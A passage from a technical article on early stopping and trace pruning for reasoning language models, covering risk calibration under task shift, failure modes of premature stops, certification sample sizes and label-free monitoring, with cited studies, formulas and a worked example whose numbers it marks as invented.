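B is the maximum number of tokens, l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets how early. With l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and B = 8,000, a trace needs a confidence above 0.45 at 4,000 tokens to continue. Suppose that correct traces on the validation questions usually reach 0.6 by then. On a task where correct traces take twice as long to reach that confidence, they might still be at 0.3 at 4,000 tokens, and the rule would stop the model on questions it was about to solve.

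### Harder questions that make a rule more cautious

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses a threshold to choose between two models. A fast model without a reasoning mode answers first. If its uncertainty is below the threshold, the program returns that answer. Otherwise, it passes the question to a slower reasoning model. One version of the uncertainty score is 1 minus the average token probability of the fast model's answer. For questions with checkable answers, the loss is 1 if the fast model's answer is wrong and the reasoning model's is right, which is similar to lost-correct risk.

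The shift experiment used 300 questions from MATH-500 to set the threshold. Each test set had 200 questions, of which 20, 40 or 60 came from the harder AIME contest. Over 100 repetitions, the average loss stayed below the target for all three mixtures. As the share of AIME questions rose, the program sent more questions to the reasoning model and saved fewer tokens.

If the fast model is less certain about harder questions, more of them cross the threshold and go to the reasoning model, which is the safe direction for an error. LearnStop's transfer from GSM8K to MATH-500 also went from easier to harder questions, but its rule stopped too soon. Whether a harder task makes a rule more cautious depends on whether the rule's score responds to the difficulty.

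The shift was also milder than in Dong and colleagues' experiment, because at least 70% of the questions in every mixture still came from MATH-500. An average below the target doesn't mean that all 100 runs stayed below it.

A cautious threshold can eliminate the token savings, because the program generates a fast answer even when it then calls the reasoning model. *PAC Reasoning* reports a separate test of a fixed, uncalibrated threshold. On MATH-500, the program sent 14% of questions to the reasoning model and saved 44% of tokens. On ZebraLogic puzzles, it sent 77% of them and used 35% more tokens than the reasoning model alone would have.

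### A task with more errors to miss

The most direct test of conformal risk control under a change of task uses finished traces. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CROP, in which a scorer rates how likely each step of a trace is to be wrong. CROP keeps the longest opening in which every score is at or below a threshold, and another model can then redo the rest. The loss is 1 if the kept part contains a step that the dataset's labels mark as wrong.

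The scorer and the threshold both came from one dataset and were applied to the other, with a target risk of 5%. The risk rose to 14.8% when they were moved from Arithmetic, a set of generated calculations, to GSM8K, and was 5.1% in the opposite direction.

The number of errors probably explains this difference. About 8% of the Arithmetic traces contain a wrong step, compared with about 21% of the GSM8K traces. A threshold tuned on Arithmetic can let most errors through and still meet a 5% target, because Arithmetic has few errors. The same threshold lets far more errors through on GSM8K. Trace length can't explain the difference, because traces average just under seven steps in both datasets.

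The 5.1% risk in the other direction is weak evidence of successful transfer, because keeping every Arithmetic trace whole would have given a risk of only about 8%.

### When the mix of questions changes

A guarantee for the average question can hold even when risk differs widely between kinds of question. Cheung and colleagues used thresholds tuned separately on each dataset and found a risk of 2.8% for traces of two to five steps and 9.7% for traces of ten or more. Among the Arithmetic problems, the risk rose from 2.3% at the lowest difficulty to 7.3% at the highest. If a service started to receive more long or difficult problems, its overall risk would rise even if the risk within each group stayed the same.

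Group-conditional risk control addresses this by setting a separate threshold for each group. If group g makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the questions and has risk $R_g$, the overall risk is

$$R = \sum_g \pi_g R_g$$

If every $R_g$ is at most 5%, the total is at most 5% for any mix of the groups.

Each group needs enough calibration questions of its own, and the program must be able to identify a question's group when it applies the threshold. CROP can group traces by length because it works on finished traces. An early-exit rule has to decide before the trace's length is known, but it could group questions by subject or answer format.

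Using a separate threshold for each group doesn't help if the questions or traces within the groups change. For example, a new prompt template could change how the model writes in every group. Cheung and colleagues note that changes to the prompts, the model, the scorer or the labelling rules can require recalibration.

### How much the risk can rise

A simple bound limits the damage from any shift. Let P be the distribution of questions and traces during calibration, and Q the distribution in use. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event:

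$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \,\bigl|P(A) - Q(A)\bigr|$$

For a fixed threshold, losing a question is one such event. Its probability therefore can't rise by more than this distance:

$$R_Q \le R_P + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

If Learn-then-Test certified a risk of at most α with 95% confidence, the risk in use is at most α plus the distance, with the same confidence.

The bound is useful if most of the traffic stays the same. Suppose that 10% of a service's questions come from a new source and the rest still follow the old distribution. The distance is then at most 0.1, so a 5% guarantee becomes a 15% guarantee. The actual rise may be much smaller. With Qwen3-8B and the fixed budget tuned on GSM8K, replacing 10% of the GSM8K questions with MATH-500 questions would give a risk of

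$$0.9 \times 3.2\% + 0.1 \times 22.6\% = 5.1\%$$

A tenth of the traffic would thus be enough to use up the whole safety margin.

The bound is almost uninformative when the task changes completely. GSM8K and MATH-500 have practically no questions in common, so the distance between them is close to 1, and the bound allows the rule to fail on every question. The risk that matters is how often the rule stops too soon, which can be the same for two sets of completely different questions. Measuring that risk requires labelled questions from the new task.

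### What applies to pruning a pool of traces

All of these tests concern a single trace or a single answer, so their figures, such as 18 failures in 44 pairs, don't apply to pruning a pool of traces and taking a vote.

The certification method does carry over. An operator can count a loss whenever the vote over all traces is right and the vote after pruning is wrong. The operator can then use Learn-then-Test to check retention ratios from the most cautious down, say 90%, 75%, 50% and 25%, stopping at the first one that fails. Learn-then-Test makes no assumptions about how the confidence score works or how similar the traces are. Each calibration question counts only once, however many traces it has, because traces of the same question share its difficulty and pitfalls. The guarantee would again apply only to questions like those in the calibration set.

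The effect of trace length probably carries over too. With Qwen3-8B, 2,048 tokens is longer than the average GSM8K trace but less than a third of the average GPQA-Diamond trace, so a rule that prunes at that point would be using a much smaller share of a typical trace after a move from GSM8K to GPQA-Diamond.

The reassuring results from *PAC Reasoning* don't apply to pruning with a fixed confidence threshold. When confidence is lower on harder questions, the choice between two models becomes more cautious, but a fixed threshold discards more traces.

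## Recognising a bad stop

Stopping can go wrong in several ways on a new task, and most of them leave signs an operator can look for. Nguyen and colleagues documented many of these failures in their November 2026 audit, which compared ten early-exit methods on five fairly small models and eight benchmarks.

### Ten methods on the same traces

The audit tests all the methods by replaying the same traces. For each question, the model writes one full trace of up to 32,768 tokens, and a program stores it. The program then steps through the trace and gives each method only the tokens up to the current point. When a method stops, the model answers from that point. The token count includes provisional answers and any other checks.

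Nguyen and colleagues compare each method with an oracle that uses hindsight. The oracle tries 12 token budgets, from 512 to 32,768, and picks the smallest one that gives the right answer to each question. Their efficiency measure, TITE (target-integrated token efficiency), compares costs at many levels of accuracy. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without reasoning and $a_H$ is the oracle's accuracy, then

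$$a(q) = a_0 + q\,(a_H - a_0) \qquad \text{TITE} = \int_0^1 \min\left(1,\ \frac{C_H(q)}{C_m(q)}\right)dq$$

Here $C_m(q)$ is the token limit per question at which method m first answers a share a(q) of all questions correctly, and $C_H(q)$ is the same limit for the oracle. Suppose accuracy is 40% without reasoning and 80% for the oracle, so the halfway target is 60%. If the oracle reaches that target with a limit of 1,000 tokens per question and the method needs 2,500, the method scores 0.4 there. A method that never exceeds 70% accuracy scores zero at every higher target, so its TITE can't exceed 0.75.

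The table gives the best TITE that any method achieved:

| Model | Maths and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.241 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.381 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.207 | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.382 | 0.058 | 0.141 |

On code, the best score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. No method was best throughout the table, and seven came first or tied for first at least once.

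No real rule could match the oracle. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is only guessing will probably be right at at least one of the 12 budgets, and that counts as a success for the oracle. One of the two factual benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so this probably makes the factual scores look worse than they should.

A high TITE doesn't mean a method is safe, either. Gemma's TITE of 0.406 on maths and science came from a policy that stops when enough of the other methods would stop. With that policy, Gemma's accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 60.4% for full reasoning.

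### Stopping before the answer is ready

Nguyen and colleagues broke down the failures for two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, and found that most methods failed mainly by stopping too early. Stopping too early can lose nearly all the benefit of reasoning. With DeepSeek-8B on maths and science, a trained scorer called TERMINATOR reached 28.6% accuracy, compared with 26.9% without any reasoning and 76.6% with full reasoning.

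One sign of a premature stop is that the provisional answer changes with the wording of the prompt used to get it. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted traces on competition maths and requested an answer in two different wordings at each point. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. A model has to write something when prompted for an answer, so an early answer is often a placeholder. Mo and colleagues used the second wording only for diagnosis, and didn't test a stopping rule based on it.

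Confidence in a short provisional answer can be misleading for code. DEER, one of the methods in the audit, pauses a trace at words such as "wait", requests a short provisional answer, and stops if the average probability of the answer's tokens is above 0.95. Twenty tokens are enough for an option letter or a number, but the first 20 tokens of a program are mostly imports and a function declaration, which the model can write confidently before it has solved anything. Nguyen and colleagues lengthened the provisional answers to 100 tokens for code, but the scores were still poor.

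### One trace that keeps giving the same answer

Many rules stop a trace once several provisional answers in a row agree. In an example from Mo and colleagues, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters answered 37 at ten checks in a row, 64 tokens apart, and later corrected itself to 46, the right answer. A rule that needed three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37.

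Waiting for more matches makes bad stops less common, but it also reduces the token savings. A rule that needed 12 matches saved 32% of tokens, and 10.6% of its stops returned an answer that the trace later abandoned. Of these 216 stops, 155 returned a wrong answer where the full trace would have been right, which is the loss that lost-correct risk counts. Another 16 returned a right answer where the full trace would have been wrong, and in the other 45 both answers were wrong. With 24 matches, the share of such stops fell to 7.0% and the token savings fell to 13%.

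Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule on two models and three maths benchmarks. On the questions they used for selection, no version saved 10% of tokens without losing more than one point of accuracy. On a separate training set, 478 versions had passed at least one of the study's three tests. An operator who tuned and tested on the same questions could therefore easily have picked a rule that fails on new ones.

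Repeated agreement within a trace is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because each provisional answer comes from nearly the same text as the one before. If that text contains a mistake, all the answers inherit it. Separate traces start afresh, though their errors are often correlated.

DEER did much better in the same experiment. At one threshold it saved 28.2% of tokens and lost only 0.33 points, and it also passed on new questions and on two other models. These results were all on competition maths, with a threshold chosen for the purpose. In the audit, DEER used a fixed threshold of 0.95 and lost 5.1 points on maths and science with GPT-OSS-20B and 11.6 with Qwen3.5-4B.

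### Many traces that agree too soon

Parallel-Probe applies the same idea to a pool of traces. DeepConf's 95% rule counts only finished traces, but Parallel-Probe also counts provisional answers from unfinished ones. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, describe the procedure:

1. Run all the traces side by side, and request a provisional answer from each one every 500 tokens.
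2. Do nothing during a warm-up period of, say, 12 checks.
3. After that, drop any trace that has disagreed with the majority at each of the last k checks.
4. Stop everything once the majority answer has stayed the same for u checks in a row.

With 64 traces from Qwen3-8B on three sets of contest maths, this method used 25.1% fewer tokens than a plain vote, and average accuracy was 68.5% compared with 68.6%. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Removing the warm-up lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 25.8% to 23.5% on two of the contests.

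Zheng and colleagues justify early stopping by measuring when the majority settles. On average, the final majority answer took the lead for good after 31% of the longest trace's length. But they could identify that point only in hindsight, and the final majority answer isn't always right.

Dropping the traces that disagree with the majority can also make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the right answer is 60, but after the warm-up 40 of 64 traces answer 48, ten answer 60, and the other 14 give scattered answers. If all the traces ran to the end, 18 of the 40 would switch to 60, which would then win by 28 votes to 22. If Parallel-Probe has already dropped the 24 traces that disagreed, the same 18 still switch, but 48 wins by 22 votes to 18.

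Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, found an HMMT problem on which 89% of DeepSeek-8B's traces first gave the same wrong answer, which stayed the most common answer until about halfway through. Across the contest, they report that Parallel-Probe cut accuracy from 70% to 35%. When they tuned it to preserve accuracy, it saved at most 4% of tokens. Zheng and colleagues' own tests on HMMT showed much smaller losses, such as 1.8 points with Qwen3-8B, so the damage evidently depends on the model and the settings. Chen and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method.

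As with a plain vote, more traces don't help if most of them share the mistake. *FoE* (2026) points out that extra traces can't prevent a wrong stop when a wrong answer's probability at a checkpoint is above the agreement threshold.

A warning sign is a lead that rests on unfinished traces. MARS, Chen and colleagues' method, estimates the probability $q_j$ that each unfinished trace j will change its answer, and compares the leader's margin over each rival k with the damage that such changes could do:

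$$\text{stop if}\quad V_{\text{leader}} - V_k \ \ge\ \sum_j q_j\,c_j \quad\text{for every rival } k$$

If trace j switches its answer, the lead shrinks by at most $c_j$ votes. This is 2 if the trace now votes for the leader, since the leader would lose a vote and the rival could gain one. It is 1 if the trace votes for a third answer, and −1 if it votes for the rival. Suppose the leader has 300 votes and the rival 150, and only traces voting for the leader are unfinished, each with a 30% chance of switching. If 100 are unfinished, the expected loss is at most 60 votes, less than the lead of 150, so it is safe to stop. If all 300 are unfinished, the expected loss could be 180 votes, more than the lead, so the traces should continue.

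MARS estimates the switching probabilities from 16 complete warm-up traces per question, and lowers the penalties of 2 and 1 if they look too high given those traces. On three maths contests, it used 25% to 47% fewer tokens than a plain vote, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. Its formal guarantee is only that the answer will match the full vote's, and it covers only a stricter version that uses the true switching probabilities. If the full vote would be wrong, MARS returns the wrong answer sooner. Bahuguna found that the full vote was often wrong for small models on GPQA-Diamond, even when their traces largely agreed.

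### Reasoning that continues after the stop

After its reasoning is closed, a model may keep reasoning in the final answer, trying alternatives and correcting itself. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for reopened reasoning markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". Nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early exits contained at least one. The rate for Gemma started at about 20% and fell towards zero at later exits, while GPT-OSS-20B had almost none. Stopping later doesn't always help, because Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose again near the end of its traces.

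Words such as "actually" in an answer can be a sign of a bad stop, and an operator needs only the answer's text to check for them. Good answers can also contain these words, so the operator should check whether they appear more often after a stop than after full reasoning. Long answers after a stop are also suspicious, and counting only the reasoning tokens would make these stops look like savings.

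### A right answer without its reasons

In the egg problem from the first section, a trace might stop at the step where 13 eggs remain after breakfast, and the model might still answer $18. The answer is right, but the visible working leaves out the four eggs used for baking.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this by having another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well the retained reasoning supported the answer, from 10 to 100. They compared four early-exit methods with full reasoning on four models and four benchmarks. Among right answers, the early exits scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. The typical loss was 5 to 13 points on MMLU-Pro and 10 to 32 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. These ranges exclude the early-exit method TERMINATOR, which did far worse in several cases.

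A shortened trace inevitably omits whatever came later. Full reasoning also has flaws. Among its outputs that scored below 50, the most common fault was reasoning that contradicted the final answer. These problems matter less for a majority vote, which counts only final answers, than for a person who needs the reasoning to check a medical or legal answer.

A low support score may also indicate a wrong answer. For GPT-OSS-20B with full reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the score averaged 85.2 for right answers and 43.6 for wrong ones. However, the judge had access to reference information about the questions, which an operator wouldn't have, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice.

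### Checks that cost more than they save

Provisional answers use tokens too. Suppose a rule requests a 32-token provisional answer after every 64 tokens of reasoning, and stops at token 4,000 of a trace that would have run to 5,500. It avoids 1,500 tokens of reasoning but uses 62 × 32 = 1,984 tokens on provisional answers. For code, a complete provisional answer can run to thousands of tokens, so Nguyen and colleagues left methods that need one out of their main coding comparison.

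The only reliable sign of a bad stop is the total token count, including every check. An operator should compare it with the counts for answering directly and for full reasoning. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B was right 52.4% of the time without reasoning, 46.5% with DEER, and 45.9% with EntroCut, a similar method based on entropy. Both methods also used more tokens than answering directly. The audit assumes that the model never has to reprocess a trace after a check, so actual usage could be higher.

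### When further reasoning spoils a right answer

Running every trace to its end isn't always safer. Nguyen and colleagues took each right answer that a method had produced and looked at what other methods returned from later points in the same trace. The table gives the percentage of those later answers that were wrong, for three of the models:

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
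|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 0.83 | 1.40 | 9.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 13.33 | 17.34 | 19.46 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 9.66 | 17.90 | 8.60 |
| HaluEval (yes-or-no factual questions) | 6.57 | 20.59 | 3.13 |

Some of these reversals happen by chance, because the model samples its answers at random. To separate chance from real deterioration, Nguyen and colleagues chose exit points at random and generated eight answers at each. For every pair of exits, they recorded how far the success rate fell from the earlier to the later one, counting a rise as zero. If the model is right 8, 6 and 8 times out of 8 at three exits, the only fall is 25 percentage points, and the average over the three pairs is 8.3. They then subtracted the average fall that chance would produce if the true success rate never fell.

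The remaining deterioration was 1.2 points on average, and 3.6 for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA. This is real but modest, although these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. In one TruthfulQA trace, GPT-OSS-20B correctly identified both A and B as right answers. It then introduced an exception for trade secrets, dropped A, and never returned to the correct answer.

The written reasoning doesn't always show when a trace switches between right and wrong answers. In a close reading of traces that kept switching, 23 of 56 reversals happened while the text still supported the same answer. Generating several answers from the same point can expose this instability, but it takes more compute.

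Continuing to reason is clearly better on maths, where Mo and colleagues found that it corrected 155 answers and spoiled 16. But it can be worse on factual questions, where DeepSeek-8B was right 54.0% of the time with full reasoning and 56.5% with DEER's early stopping.

### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the right response is to stop without answering. The last sentence of the egg problem asks how much the woman makes each day at the market. Without the rest of the problem, nobody can answer that, but a vote over 40 traces would still return a number. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such ill-posed questions. The models declined to answer less than 7% of the time on three of four maths sets, and about 9% of the time on the fourth.

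However, the reasoning traces often contain signs that information is missing. Xie and colleagues compared traces for intact grade-school maths problems and versions with information removed, and collected 102 phrases that signal missing information, such as "cannot determine" and "without specifics". Their two stopping rules count these phrases every 250 tokens.

The Maxwise rule divides the count by the number of tokens so far. It records the highest ratio that the trace reaches on each of 200 answerable calibration questions. With a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 191st of these ratios in ascending order. A new trace stops if its ratio exceeds the threshold, and the service can then ask the user for the missing details.

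The Renewal rule compares the number of phrases, $N_t$, with the number expected after t tokens. If μ is the average gap between phrases in the calibration traces and σ its standard deviation, the rule computes

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\,\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

With μ and σ both 500 tokens, a normal trace should contain about four phrases after 2,000 tokens. A trace with ten has $Z_t = (10-4)/2 = 3$. If the rule adjusts for eight checks, its cut-off is about 2.5, so the rule stops this trace.

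Xie and colleagues set every threshold on grade-school maths and tested it elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions that each rule stopped by mistake, followed by the percentage of ill-posed questions that it stopped:

| Rule | Competition maths | School and college maths | GPQA (science) | HLE (expert questions, no maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 20.7 / 61.5 | 12.9 / 39.9 | 42.4 / 32.1 | 23.7 / 10.9 |
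| DEER's confidence score | 16.7 / 62.3 | 20.2 / 52.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Renewal | 1.1 / 71.2 | 0.8 / 66.4 | 1.4 / 24.9 | 4.8 / 24.6 |
| Maxwise | 3.2 / 73.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 | 2.6 / 32.4 | 6.0 / 31.3 |

The phrase counts kept false stops near or below 5% even on new subjects, while length and token confidence did not. A probe on the model's activations was also unreliable on tasks it wasn't trained on. With two 14-billion-parameter models, it wrongly stopped 31% to 41% of the answerable questions in the table's two maths sets.

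On science, though, the phrase counts caught far fewer of the ill-posed questions. Stripped questions that may still have been answerable explain little of the drop. GPT-5.4 Pro classified 43 of 50 sampled GPQA questions as unanswerable, and Maxwise stopped only 36% of those. A classifier trained on the test traces detected considerably more, so the traces contained signs of an ill-posed question that the list of phrases missed.

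The choice of phrases matters because ordinary hesitation is a poor sign of an ill-posed question. Adding phrases with "wait" and "alternatively" to the list increased false stops on some benchmarks. Traces that end within 250 tokens are never checked, because they finish before the first check.

Nguyen and colleagues' audit also includes the method, which preserved accuracy almost perfectly but saved few tokens. The small saving is expected, because the audit's questions all have answers and the method is meant not to intervene on such questions.

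## Setting up and monitoring pruning on a new task

An operator with questions from the new task can test for most of these failures before any user sees an answer. At every stage, the safe alternative is full voting, in which every trace runs to its end and its answer counts as a vote.

1. **Define the workload.** Write down the model, the prompt template, the sampling settings, the kinds of question and the share of each. If nobody can predict what questions will arrive, keep full voting.
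2. **Label a sample.** Draw questions at random from real traffic and divide them into a development set and a calibration set. To certify a risk below 5%, the calibration set needs at least 59 questions. With fewer, keep full voting.
3. **Generate unpruned traces.** Use as many traces per question as the service does, let them all finish, and store the token probabilities, so that a program can replay any pruning rule on the same records. If only a handful of development questions have both right and wrong traces, the ranking test will be too imprecise, so keep full voting.
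4. **Test the ranking** within each development question. Keep full voting unless the average AUROC is convincingly above 0.5.
5. **Choose retention ratios.** Drop any ratio at which the pruned vote does no better than a vote over equally many random traces. If none is left, keep full voting.
6. **Set the threshold on the calibration set.** Certify the remaining candidates with Learn-then-Test, starting with the most cautious. If that one fails, keep full voting.
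7. **Compare costs.** Set the certified rule against a plain vote over fewer traces, random pruning and a fixed token budget, all at the same total cost. If nothing certified is cheaper than full voting, keep full voting.

### What counts as the same workload

The mix of questions belongs in the definition because one threshold can be too loose for hard questions and too strict for easy ones. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that declines to answer when confidence is low, which was meant to keep the error rate among its answers below 10%. They tuned it on school science questions split equally among easy, medium and hard, then raised the hard share to half. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials.

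Part of that figure comes from defining difficulty by the model's own confidence. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, the figure was 31%. Separate thresholds for the three groups reduced it to 2%.

Changing the prompt can also make the old threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate under the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Rewording the prompt in formal language had almost no effect. An operator can't easily tell in advance which edits are harmless, so any change to the prompt is a reason to test the threshold again.

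### How many questions certification needs

A loss here is a question that the full vote gets right and the pruned vote gets wrong. If a rule's true risk were 5%, the probability of seeing no losses in n questions would be 0.95ⁿ. Certification at 95% confidence requires this to be at most 0.05:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

So the minimum is 59. With 58 questions the probability is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.0485.

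An operator who tests two families of rules, such as confidence pruning and a fixed token budget, has two chances of certifying an unsafe rule. Splitting the 5% error allowance equally gives each family 2.5%, which raises the minimum to 72.

One loss makes a large difference, because the test must then count the probability of zero losses and of exactly one:

$$0.95^n + n\,(0.05)\,(0.95)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

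The smallest n that satisfies this is 93. The table gives the number of questions needed for each number of losses:

| Losses in the calibration set | One family | Two families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 72 |
| 1 | 93 | 110 |
| 2 | 124 | 142 |
| 3 | 153 | 173 |

Dong and colleagues had 99 calibration questions for Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond. With that many, a rule could pass with one loss if they tested a single family of rules, but with none if they tested two. LearnStop saved 19.2% of tokens when they certified it alone, but the saving was only 7.6% when they certified it alongside fixed budgets and deployed the passing rule that used the fewest tokens.

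The 59-question minimum is also too small for most useful rules. A rule with a true risk of 1% has a 45% chance of failing because it loses at least one question. With 200 questions and up to four losses allowed, the same rule passes 95% of the time. The operator must choose the number of questions in advance, since adding more until the rule passes would invalidate the test.

For certification, an expert has to mark only the calibration questions on which the full vote and the pruned vote give different answers, because only those can be losses. The expert should mark them carefully. Salem and colleagues found that random label errors made their rule answer fewer questions, 57% instead of 85% when 5% of labels were wrong. In a count of lost votes, label errors can instead hide losses, because a real loss goes uncounted if the full vote is right but the answer key is wrong.

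### Making the costs equal

Pruning spends tokens on traces that it then discards. If a service starts N traces of T tokens, pauses them at token a and finishes K of them, the cost in complete traces is

$$M = \frac{N a + K(T-a)}{T}$$

Sampling 64 traces of 10,000 tokens, pausing them at 2,048 tokens and finishing only eight uses as many tokens as about 19.5 complete traces. A vote over the eight selected traces therefore has to be more accurate than a plain vote over 19. Random pruning is useful only as a diagnostic, because a plain vote over the same number of finished traces uses fewer tokens.

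A fixed token budget is also a strong baseline. Across Dong and colleagues' 15 combinations of model and task, certified budgets saved 20.5% of tokens on average and LearnStop saved 22.7%. LearnStop saved up to 17.0 percentage points more than the budget on some workloads and up to 14.3 points less on others. Certifying both and deploying the one that used fewer tokens saved 23.7% on average.

Token prices can reduce the saving from pruning, because a rule that pauses a trace may have to send the text so far back to the model. LearnStop saved 50.6% with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, assuming the server kept that text in memory. The saving fell to nothing when each re-sent token cost a quarter as much as a generated one. A pruning rule that pauses once would lose less than LearnStop, which has 14 checkpoints.

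### An illustration: from mathematics to contract law

The numbers in this example are invented. A company answers maths questions by starting 64 traces, pausing each at 4,000 tokens and finishing only the 16 with the highest confidence. A complete maths trace is about 12,000 tokens long, so this rule uses about as many tokens as 32 complete traces, half of what finishing all 64 would use. The company now wants to answer multiple-choice questions about contracts, each with four options.

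The contract traces run to about 3,000 tokens, so the old rule would never pause one. The operator moves the pause to 1,000 tokens, again a third of the way through, and collects 120 labelled development questions. Of these, 45 have both right and wrong traces. The average within-question AUROC is 0.56 (standard error 0.03), so the ranking is probably better than chance but weak.

The full vote is right on 90 of the 120 questions. A vote over the 32 most confident traces also gets 90 right, compared with an average of 89 for 32 random traces. With 16 traces, the confident ones get 86 right and random ones 87, so the operator drops the old ratio of 16 in 64. The one-question lead with 32 traces does not prove that selecting by confidence helps, and a cautious operator would give up on pruning. This operator continues because testing a smaller plain vote requires calibration traces anyway.

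The calibration set has 200 more questions. Three families share the error allowance equally, so each gets 1.67%. At that level, a result with three losses passes (p = 0.009), but one with four fails (p = 0.026).

| Family | Candidate | Tokens saved | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence pruning | Finish 48 of 64 | 17% | 1 | Pass |
| Confidence pruning | Finish 32 of 64 | 33% | 3 | Pass |
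| Plain vote | 48 traces | 25% | 1 | Pass |
| Plain vote | 32 traces | 50% | 2 | Pass |
| Plain vote | 16 traces | 75% | 6 | Fail |
| Fixed token budget | 2,500 tokens per trace | 17% | 2 | Pass |
| Fixed token budget | 2,000 tokens per trace | 33% | 5 | Fail |

The operator deploys the plain vote over 32 traces, without pruning. Pruning 64 traces down to 32 also gives 32 votes, but it generates the first 1,000 tokens of the 32 discarded traces as well. Confidence pruning would have used the fewest tokens only if it had passed with 15 or fewer finished traces, and the development set results gave no reason to expect that.

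Generating the test traces took 61 million tokens. Pruning now saves 96,000 tokens per request, so the savings exceed that amount after 640 requests. The certificate covers only the harm from using fewer votes. The full vote was itself wrong on a quarter of the development questions, and whether it is accurate enough for contract law has to be decided separately.

### Monitoring without labels

After deployment, a service that prunes can record the share of traces pruned, the length of traces and the distribution of confidence with almost no overhead. The share pruned is informative only if the confidence threshold is fixed. A rule that always finishes 16 of 64 traces prunes the same share whatever the questions are, and DeepConf nearly does too, because it resets its threshold for each question. In these cases, the operator should track the cut-off values instead. Trace length needs particular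 attention, because most of the unsafe transfers in Dong and colleagues' tests went from short traces to longer ones.

None of these records shows whether pruning changed an answer. Dong and colleagues point out that operators can't detect a loss from served answers, because the pruning rule stops the model from producing the answer needed for comparison. For a small random sample of requests, the service can finish every trace and compare the full vote with the pruned one.

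Every loss is a disagreement, so the rate of disagreement is an upper limit on the lost-correct risk. If the votes agree on all of 299 sampled requests, the risk is below 1% with 95% confidence, without any labeling. A service that gets 1,000 requests a day and samples one in 50 would need 15 days to collect the sample.

The limit can be loose, because some disagreements correct a wrong answer and others replace one wrong answer with another. More seriously, both votes can give the same wrong answer. If the model has become worse at the new questions, disagreement may stay low while accuracy falls.

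### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

Distance from the calibration questions is not necessarily a sign of error. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for language models that choose from a fixed list of options. The system measures how far a question's internal representation lies from those of familiar questions, and an early version included this distance in the score used to decide whether to answer.

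The score was trained on two unfamiliar tasks and learned to treat distance from the familiar tasks as a sign of error. This pattern held for banking requests with 77 possible categories, on which the smaller model's accuracy was 18%, compared with 73% on familiar tasks. It did not hold for an easier set of requests that included "none of the above", or for general-knowledge questions that resembled the familiar ones but that the model got wrong with high confidence. Distance alone ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Including distance in the score raised the number of tests that exceeded their error limit from 16 to 20 of 81 for the smaller model, and from 9 to 19 for the larger.

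The same mismatch appears in other fields. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a detector of unusual inputs flagged 43% of harmless periods on one radio channel and only 13% of severely degraded periods on another. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that detected shifts did not always lower the model's performance.

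Saeed and colleagues therefore use distance to raise an alarm and choose a threshold. They certify one threshold on familiar data and another on the two unfamiliar tasks, and after an alarm the system uses the stricter threshold. They simulated streams that switched to general-knowledge questions and compared this method with keeping a single threshold. The share of streams with an error rate above 10% after the switch fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, and from 100% to 84% for the larger.

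The stricter threshold helped in most streams but not all. With the smaller model, on the requests that included "none of the above", the share above the limit rose from 20% to 38%. The system answered fewer questions there, but its remaining answers were no safer. A later analysis found that always using the stricter threshold exceeded the limit least often, though Saeed and colleagues want to confirm this on new data.

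In their system, a stricter setting answers less often. In pruning, a stricter confidence threshold would discard more traces, which is the wrong response to an alarm. The equivalent response in pruning is to keep more traces or return to full voting until the operator has recalibrated. Recalibration restored control of the risk in all of Dong and colleagues' transfers.

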